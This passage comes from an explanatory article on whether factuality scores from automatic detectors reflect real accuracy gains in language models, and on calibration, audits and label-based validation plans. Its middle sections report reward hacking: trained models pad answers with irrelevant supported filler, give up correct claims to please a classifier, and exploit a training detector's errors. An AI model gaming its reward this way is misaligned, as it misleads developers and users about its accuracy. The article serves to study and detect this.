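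FAITH's training shortened the model's biographies from an average of 274 words to 3, mainly because the first stage used short answers as examples. Most of the model's replies to general requests contained no claims, and VeriScore assigns such replies a precision of zero. Excluding those replies raises the model's precision on these requests from 10.1% to 78.1%.

FactGRPO gives credit for any supported claim, relevant or not, and its relevance term adds at most 0.1 to the reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version trained without that term wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and call this reward hacking. But the figure was between 36% and 46% for all methods that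 gave long answers, so there is no sign that this reward made such claims more common.

FactGRPO did worse on a test with known answers. On 1,000 short factual questions, the untrained model gave 34 right and 154 wrong answers and declined the rest. FactGRPO gave 52 right and 534 wrong. The supervised training before the reward stage had already caused almost all of this change, as well as the drop on TruthfulQA.

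FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by precision. In a rerun of its original setting, it beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the published results. But judges preferred its answers to the ordinary model's 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The rerun used substitute reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of that gap.

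FactAlign had the most encouraging result. The version its developers released scored 2.7 points higher than the original model on a combined measure of precision and recall, with fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers replaced web search with Wikipedia. Their own retrained version, which used a smaller model and left out part of the training data, lost 2.6 points.

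### Different evidence and a human audit

The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, perhaps because an article about one person rarely supports general filler.

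Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They judged whether the evidence supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84% of those. They confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so VeriScore probably underestimates precision.

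The audit also checked the labels used to filter out irrelevant claims. The two researchers confirmed 99% of the claims the filter kept and 55% of those it removed, so the filter makes answers look less relevant than they are.

These results pool all six models. Fifty claims per model are too few to show whether VeriScore's error rates changed with training.

### Weighing the two studies

The two studies trained their models very differently, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, 11% of the published number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward hardly rose during training, so the run is weak evidence about what happens when a model is strongly optimised for the score. They also ran each method only once, on one small model, and had to replace some components that the original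 developers had not released.

*Only Say What You Know* reports a third result, from four models trained with a VeriScore reward. VeriScore's combined measure of precision and recall, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 61.5 to 68.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, the model family that Chen and colleagues used, and from 67.5 to 69.2 on Qwen3-14B. It fell slightly on two smaller Qwen models. The reward can therefore raise the detector score on at least some models, but this test also relied on VeriScore, so it can't show whether accuracy improved.

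Small differences in evaluation also make the two main studies harder to compare. Both tested the same untrained model, but its precision on biographies was 25.9% in one and about 35% in the other, partly because the prompts differed. That gap is nearly half the gain that Chen and colleagues reported.

The large score gain in the first study is probably reproducible with enough training. The evidence that the gain reflects better accuracy is much weaker, and the ablation gives good reason to doubt it, because the best score came with the least preferred answers.

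Human labels would show whether the gain is real. Fact-checkers who don't know which model wrote an answer could label claims from the untrained and fully trained models, on the same prompts, for truth and relevance. If the real gain is near 23 points, a few hundred claims per model, spread over many answers, should be enough to detect it. The same labels would show whether VeriScore accepts a larger share of false claims from the trained model than from the untrained one. Repeating the full training several times would show how much the result depends on chance.

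### Rewarding a model through its activations

Web searches make a reward slow and expensive, so some researchers use classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled claims using web search, and the researchers trained classifiers to reproduce its labels. During reinforcement learning, one set of classifiers flagged doubtful claims. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each one, and other classifiers rewarded good retractions and corrections. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini directly would have cost an estimated $344,000.

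The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of this depends on running the classifiers while the model answers and adding the model's corrections to the text. The trained model alone made 10% fewer unsupported claims, down from 17.5 to 15.8 per answer. It made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so the drop did not come from making fewer claims overall.

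The model also learned to give up supported claims that the classifier had flagged by mistake, because keeping a claim always earned zero reward. It kept between 29% and 43% of these claims before training and almost none afterward. These mistaken flags were fairly rare, at about 1.3 per answer compared with 9.6 correct flags, and the 58% figure accounts for them.

Prasad and colleagues did not report accuracy by an independent measure. They audited examples by hand, but their main figures come from Gemini, which graded the results with the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. By Gemini's grades, selection also worked well. When the untrained model wrote 256 possible responses to each flag and the reward classifiers chose among them, it fixed or properly retracted 34% of the correctly flagged claims, up from 17% with a single response. The reversal in the three-answer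 example did not appear, but Gemini's grades would not reveal a reversal caused by errors it shares with the classifiers.

It may have helped that, during training, the reward classifiers read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The trained model could therefore earn reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that, without this safeguard, training a model directly through a classifier's score made the classifier a much worse detector, even when the unwanted behaviour decreased, and the researchers had to refit it.

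A student project did have an independent measure of accuracy, because a program could check the answers to its arithmetic puzzles. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a classifier that identified a small model's correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added it to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The result shows that a classifier can be nearly perfect before training and still be unsafe to use as a reward, although arithmetic puzzles are very different from factual questions.

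### Checking with a second detector

Training on a score can make a model more accurate while making the score worse evidence of its accuracy. A developer may therefore have good reason to train on one detector and measure the result with another that played no part in training. Here is an invented case with 100 claims from each model, in which both detectors accept every true claim:

| | Before training | After training |
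|---|---|---|
| True claims | 70 | 70 |
| False claims that both detectors catch | 20 | 5 |
| False claims that fool only the training detector | 4 | 12 |
| False claims that fool only the held-out detector | 2 | 2 |
| False claims that fool both | 4 | 11 |
| Training detector's score | 78 | 93 |
| Held-out detector's score | 76 | 83 |

The training detector's score rises by 15 points and the held-out detector's by 7, but accuracy does not change. The difference between the two suggests that the model has learned to exploit errors specific to the training detector. The held-out detector's 7-point rise comes from false claims that fool both detectors, though the developer might mistake it for a real improvement.

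If the held-out score doesn't rise, the developer should doubt the gain, provided that the second detector is sensitive enough to detect an improvement of that size. If it does rise, the result is more convincing the more the second detector differs from the one used in training. Swapping the language model inside VeriScore, as Chen and colleagues did, guards against errors specific to one model but not against misleading web pages or credit for irrelevant claims. Li and colleagues used no retrieval during reinforcement learning and then measured the results with detectors that do retrieve evidence. This is a larger change, but their reward model was trained on labels that a language model assigned after reading Wikipedia passages, so some shared errors are likely.

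Amatya and colleagues scored each method's answers with every other method's reward, and the rankings often differed. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers a higher score than FLAME's answers, while KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both scored FLAME's answers higher. These rewards are all supposed to measure factuality, but with rankings this different, at least some of them must be measuring something else, such as length or format.

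Questions with known answers are a better check than another detector of the same kind, because the answer key doesn't depend on retrieved evidence. FactGRPO's extra wrong answers showed up on these questions but not in its precision on long answers. The questions cover only short answers, so long ones still need human labels.

A held-out detector also loses its value with use. If the developer scores the model with it after every training run and keeps the version with the best score, the detector's errors influence the choice of model, as in the example with 20 versions. A developer who needs frequent checks can use one detector for those and save another for the final comparison.

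## Calibrating the detector, auditing it and planning a validation study

Unlike most drug researchers, a developer can test the old and new versions of a model on the same questions, save all the answers, and ask fact-checkers to label any of them later. Labelling a sample of the new model's answers will show whether a detector score means the same thing for that model as it did for the old one, so nobody has to assume it.

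This also means that a weaker condition than the Prentice criterion is enough. Suppose the developer has calibrated the detector by using labelled answers to learn how to convert its scores into estimates of accuracy. These estimates can be too high for some of the new model's answers and too low for others and still give the right average accuracy, as long as the errors cancel out.

### The surrogate index

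Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term results into one prediction of a long-term outcome, such as employment nine years after a training programme began. They use two datasets. One is an experiment that records who received the treatment and their short-term results. The other records short-term results and the long-term outcome, but not who was treated. The calculation has three steps:

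1. In the second dataset, estimate the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term results and background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

They tried this on a job-training programme at four sites in California, ignoring the long-term outcomes at Riverside and the treatment records at the other three sites. Estimates from six quarters of data were close to the effect measured over nine years, and the standard errors for employment were 35% smaller.

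For a language model, the short-term results could be the detector's verdict and the answer's length, and the long-term outcome would be the fact-checker's label. In the running example, the old model's labels give an index of 90 for a pass and 50 for a failure. This index predicts that the new model is 82% accurate instead of 68%.

The prediction went wrong because the method relies on three assumptions, and some of them fail here. The first, that treatment is as good as random, holds when both models answer the same questions. The second is the Prentice criterion. The third is comparability, which means that the surrogates predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. Athey and colleagues point out that they cannot test the Prentice criterion because neither of their datasets contains the treatment, surrogate and outcome together. A developer can test it, because all three are available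 for every labelled answer.

Even without such data, researchers can check the index once the real outcomes are known. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with revenue measured over 18 months. From the second month onward, the two were indistinguishable. Persson and colleagues write that a single random output from a language model is a noisy surrogate, and that averaging several outputs reduces the bias. A developer can likewise average a detector's verdicts if they vary between runs.

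### Testing the average error on each new model

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn the surrogate index into a procedure for language models that checks the weaker condition instead of assuming it:

1. Label a small random sample of the old model's answers, and fit a curve that converts the detector score into a predicted label. The curve may not fall as the score rises, and its average must match the average label. A second version also takes the length of the answer into account.
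2. Score the new model's answers, convert the scores with the curve and average them.
3. Label a small sample of the new model's answers and calculate the mean error, which is the average of (label − predicted label).
4. If the mean error is significantly different from zero, recalibrate with labels from the new model or refuse to state its accuracy.

The mean error equals the new model's real accuracy minus its predicted accuracy, so the prediction is right exactly when the mean error is zero. In the running example, the mean error is 68 − 82 = −14 points. With 100 labelled claims from the new model, the test would detect an error that large nearly nine times in ten.

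They tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five systems answered every prompt: a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano scored the answers, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the reference scores.

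Calibration made a large difference to the confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the usual calculation ignores the fact that the curve itself is an estimate:

| How the 95% interval was calculated | Share containing the reference value |
|---|---|
| From raw judge scores | 0% |
| From calibrated scores, treating the curve as exact | 15–52% |
| Allowing for uncertainty in the curve | 70–89% |
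| Refitting the curve on resampled prompts and correcting its remaining bias | 93–99% |

Calibration improved rankings less. Across all settings, the raw scores ranked 91% of system pairs correctly, and calibrated scores that also used answer length ranked 94% correctly. With about 5,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, the figure was 99%.

That version cost $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring everything with GPT-5. The 14-fold saving is somewhat overstated because it leaves out the labels for the audits. At these prices, 200 labels for each of the other four systems would add $1.76. The comparison is also with labelling all 25,000 answers, when a modest random sample from each system would have given usable estimates for much less.

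The audit flagged the unhelpful system, whose quality the curve overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three systems passed. This was an easy test, since few developers would release a model built to confuse people. The coverage figures exclude that system. A separate test on programming problems produced a more realistic failure: when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high.

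The reference in the main test was GPT-5, another language model from the same company as the judge, and it scored general quality rather than truth. The results therefore show that the procedure can recover GPT-5's scores cheaply. If the judge and GPT-5 fail to penalize the same false claims, the mean error will be zero and the audit will pass.

A more general weakness is that the audit is small. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model. Suppose 10% of claims are false and the detector's verdicts correlate at 0.7 with the labels. With 100 labels, the test has only about a 15% chance of detecting a mean error of 2 percentage points, even though an error that size is enough to cancel a typical gain. A small sample makes the test easier to pass, as it does with the test of the Prentice criterion. A developer should report the confidence interval for the mean error, which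 would be about ±3 points with 200 labels, and accept the calibration only if the whole interval is within a margin chosen beforehand.

The mean error can also be zero because errors cancel. For example, the curve might overestimate accuracy on medical questions and underestimate it on history questions. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean error separately in ten bands of the score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge so that its predictions are close to right within many groups at once, such as answers from the judge's own model family. That method predicts which of two answers people prefer, so a developer would have to test it separately on factual claims.

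### Correcting the score with labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without a calibration curve:

estimated accuracy = score on all outputs − average of (verdict − label) on the labelled outputs

Suppose a detector passes 80% of a model's 10,000 claims. In a labelled sample of 500, it passes 79%, and fact-checkers find that 67% of the 500 are true. The pass rate overstates accuracy by 12 points on the sample, so the estimated accuracy for all 10,000 claims is 80 − 12 = 68%.

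*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate when the labelled outputs are separate from the rest. It simplifies to

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [e − (p − θ)²]/m

Here p is the pass rate, θ is the accuracy, e is the share of outputs on which verdict and label disagree, n is the number of outputs scored and m is the number labelled. Scoring takes little effort, so n can be large enough to make the first term almost zero. The second term depends on the labels, so scoring more outputs does not reduce it.

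A refinement called power tuning gives the detector a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimated accuracy = average label + λ × (score on all outputs − score on the labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the detector. The developer estimates the best λ from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this method and reports that nine common statistical tests kept their false-positive rates under control in about 3.7 million simulated trials, even with several judge biases at once. The paper sets a minimum of 15 labels because, with very few labels, the method can do worse than using the labels alone. That minimum is low for factuality, because if 10% of claims are false, 15 labels will include only one or two false claims on average.

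An older correction starts from the detector's error rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 passes 58.55% of outputs, the estimated accuracy is (0.5855 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 63%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges and adds an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the score and the error rates. In the paper's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

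These methods give very different answers when the labels come from a different model. The table shows their results for two new models when the developer has labels only from the old model in the running example, which is 74% accurate. One new model is more accurate, and the detector's error rates are the same as for the old model. The other is the less accurate model, for which the error rates changed.

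| Method | What it assumes has not changed | More accurate model (really 84%) | Less accurate model (really 68%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | Accuracy of passes and of failures | 76% | 82% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Gap between score and accuracy | 79% | 94% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | The detector's error rates | 84% | 114% |

Only the correction for sensitivity and specificity gives the right estimate for the first model. Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern with real preference data. When the share of positive labels in the calibration sample was 30% or 70% instead of about 51%, their method was wrong by 0.14, while the older correction was wrong by less than 0.01.

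All three methods fail on the second model, though a developer who gets 114% can at least see that the estimate is wrong. With enough labels from the new model, each method would give 68%. So a developer with old labels should prefer the correction for sensitivity and specificity, provided there is evidence that the error rates are stable. With labels from both models, precision matters more, and this correction is usually the least precise. It divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is small for a weak detector, so sampling errors are magnified. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, its intervals were nine times as wide as those from their own method when the calibration sample matched the test data.

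The correction also fails when the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula returns zero or a negative number when the reported rate is zero, so it could not account for the missed defects.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the method in more favourable conditions. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. To calculate intervals, the researchers resampled whole papers rather than single pairs, because pairs from the same paper are related. They also varied the error rates to reflect the small labelled sample. They acknowledge that the correction assumes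 the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose 10% of the old model's claims are false and the developer hopes that the new model has reduced this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labelled claims needed from each model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,200

With power-tuned inference, a detector can reduce this number to, at best, 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the labels. For a correlation of 0.7 this factor is 0.51, so the developer still needs about 1,600 labelled claims per model, even with unlimited unlabelled claims to score.

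A correlation of 0.7 is harder to reach than it sounds. The detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a correlation of only 0.66 when 10% of claims are false. It wrongly rejects 9% of all claims, because true claims are so common, and correctly rejects 9.5%. So nearly half of its rejections are mistakes. Here is what each method would need with this detector, if labels come from both models and scoring is free:

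| Method | Labelled claims per model |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight on the detector | 3,450 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | 1,900 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, estimated separately for each model | 4,700 |

Two of the methods can need more labels than estimating truthfulness from labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive when their correction beats using only labels. If 90% of claims are true and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 93% for the correction to help. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini did reach the required accuracy on an easier benchmark.

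A developer could avoid collecting nearly all of these labels by assuming that the error rates are the same for both models, since a few hundred labels would then be enough to rescale the difference in scores. But the rescaled difference can have the wrong sign. In Schultzberg's example, a real gain is measured as a loss of 0.25 points, and rescaling it by dividing by 0.85 gives a loss of 0.29 points.

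The calculation so far treats every claim as independent, but claims in the same answer tend to be true or false together. If k labelled claims come from each answer and the correlation between them is c, the developer needs 1 + (k − 1)c times as many labelled claims. With a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 3,200 to about 9,300 if 20 claims are labelled per answer, and to about 4,500 if five are. Labelling a few claims from each of many answers is therefore better than labelling every claim from a few answers.

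Asking both models the same questions reduces the number of labels needed. If the models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs about 30% fewer labels.

The cost may be lower than many developers expect. Min and colleagues estimated that checking one response costs $4. If that covers 20 claims, checking 4,500 claims from each of two models would cost about $1,800. It would cost more if the work needed doctors or lawyers, or if several people checked every claim.

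Checking the detector closely enough to trust it for a gain as small as 2 points takes as many labels as measuring that gain without a detector. With a correlation of 0.7, the developer needs about 3,200 labels per model to get an interval of ±1 point for the difference between the two models' mean errors. For a single comparison, the detector therefore helps mainly by reducing the number of labels needed through power tuning. It can reduce that number further only if what the developer learns from past changes applies to later ones that nobody labels in full.

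### Random audits after approval

A developer who starts approving changes on the score alone stops collecting the evidence that justified doing so. Schultzberg's rule sets one threshold for releasing a change and another for dropping it, so the developer measures the real effect only of changes that fall between the two. If large score gains stop bringing real improvements, the tested changes may look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that no test on those changes alone can rule out any given failure rate among the released ones.

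The remedy is to also measure the real effects of a random sample of the approved changes. The sample must be random because changes that someone already suspects are not typical of the rest. The developer then compares the sample's average effect with the prediction. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support agent, released changes are predicted to improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average.

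In a simulation, a developer considers 150 changes in each round and promises that at most 10% of releases will bring no benefit. From the seventh round, large gains in the score start to come with smaller real gains and eventually with harm, as might happen if teams learned to exploit the score.

| | No audits | 40% of releases audited |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the developer detected the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
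| Useless or harmful releases after the problem began, per run | 59 | 23 |

Without audits, the developer released about 19 changes per round, 31% of which brought no benefit. With audits, detection typically took 3.5 rounds, or about 27 audited releases. At that rate, a developer who makes only a few changes a year would wait far too long and should audit every release. Even then, small problems could take years to detect.

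Factuality should be easier to audit than the business outcomes Schultzberg has in mind, which require an A/B test. After the release, the developer can give both versions of the model the same questions and send the answers to fact-checkers. This also works for changes the developer dropped, as long as the changed model still exists. Like the confirmatory trial after an accelerated drug approval, the audit is useful only if the developer has agreed in advance to act on a bad result.

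### Common practice

Many evaluations do much less than this. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical workflow in which researchers adjust the judge's model and prompt, score all the outputs, and then report how well the scores correlate with some reference. Landesberg and Narayan say that labeling a small sample and hoping the correlation holds is ubiquitous. Chen and colleagues' training study used no human labels.

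A correlation cannot show whether the detector favours one of the models, or how the detector will behave if its settings later change. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in a judge's prompt. A prompt with mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by as much as 26.8 points, while one with mostly "no" examples did not lower it. Editing the examples between two evaluations could therefore produce a large apparent gain by accident. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four sets of them and checking the judge against human judgments on each new kind of data.

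*LLJ Cards* offers a checklist of 45 questions about the purpose of an evaluation, its criteria, and the judge's version, settings and prompt. Answering them would make a changed prompt much easier to notice. The checklist doesn't cover whether the judge makes errors at the same rates on the systems being compared, so a developer should add that question.

### A plan for a validation study

The plan below would test both the new model and the detector for a developer who fine-tunes an assistant and hopes to reduce false claims from 10% to 8%. The numbers are examples, and the developer should set the actual values before seeing any results.

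1. Define the endpoint. The main measure is the share of an answer's claims that are false, averaged over answers. The number of relevant true claims per question must not fall by more than 5%, and the share of declined questions must not rise by more than 2 points. These limits stop the model from succeeding by leaving things out.

2. Define the intervention class. It might include all fine-tuning of this base model on new question-and-answer data. It would exclude added search tools, changes of base model and any training that used the detector's score.

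3. Freeze the detector. This covers its model version, prompt, examples, threshold and search settings. If any of them changes, the developer must score both models again and collect new labels to recalibrate.

4. Collect labels from both models. Both answer the same 900 randomly chosen questions, and fact-checkers label five random claims from each answer, or 9,000 claims in all. They do not know which model wrote an answer or what the detector decided. Experts recheck a few hundred claims against other sources, to find errors that the detector and the fact-checkers share.

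5. Test the new model. The developer estimates the difference in false claims with power-tuned inference and calculates the interval by resampling whole questions. The model passes if the 95% interval excludes zero and the other limits hold. The sample is large enough without help from the detector, so a weak detector cannot ruin the study.

6. Test the detector. The developer reports its sensitivity, specificity and mean error for each model, with an interval for each difference between models. If the interval for the difference in mean errors extends beyond ±1 point, this comparison does not show that the detector treats the two models alike.

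7. Set the stopping rule. Fact-checkers label the questions in random order, and the developer looks at the results once, halfway through. The study stops early for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001, but it stops for harm if the p-value is below 0.05. CAST, by contrast, had a formal boundary only for benefit.

8. Keep a record of every change in the class. Each study adds one pair of effects, on the score and on accuracy, measured on separate sets of questions. After a few dozen changes, the developer can estimate the surrogate threshold effect, adding a margin because a short record can make it too low.

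9. Audit approvals based on the score. If the record supports a threshold, the developer can release changes above it without full labelling, but still sends a random share of them through steps 4 to 6. Score-based approval ends if the audited gains fall clearly below the prediction, or if a change falls outside the class. The developer then returns to labelling every change.
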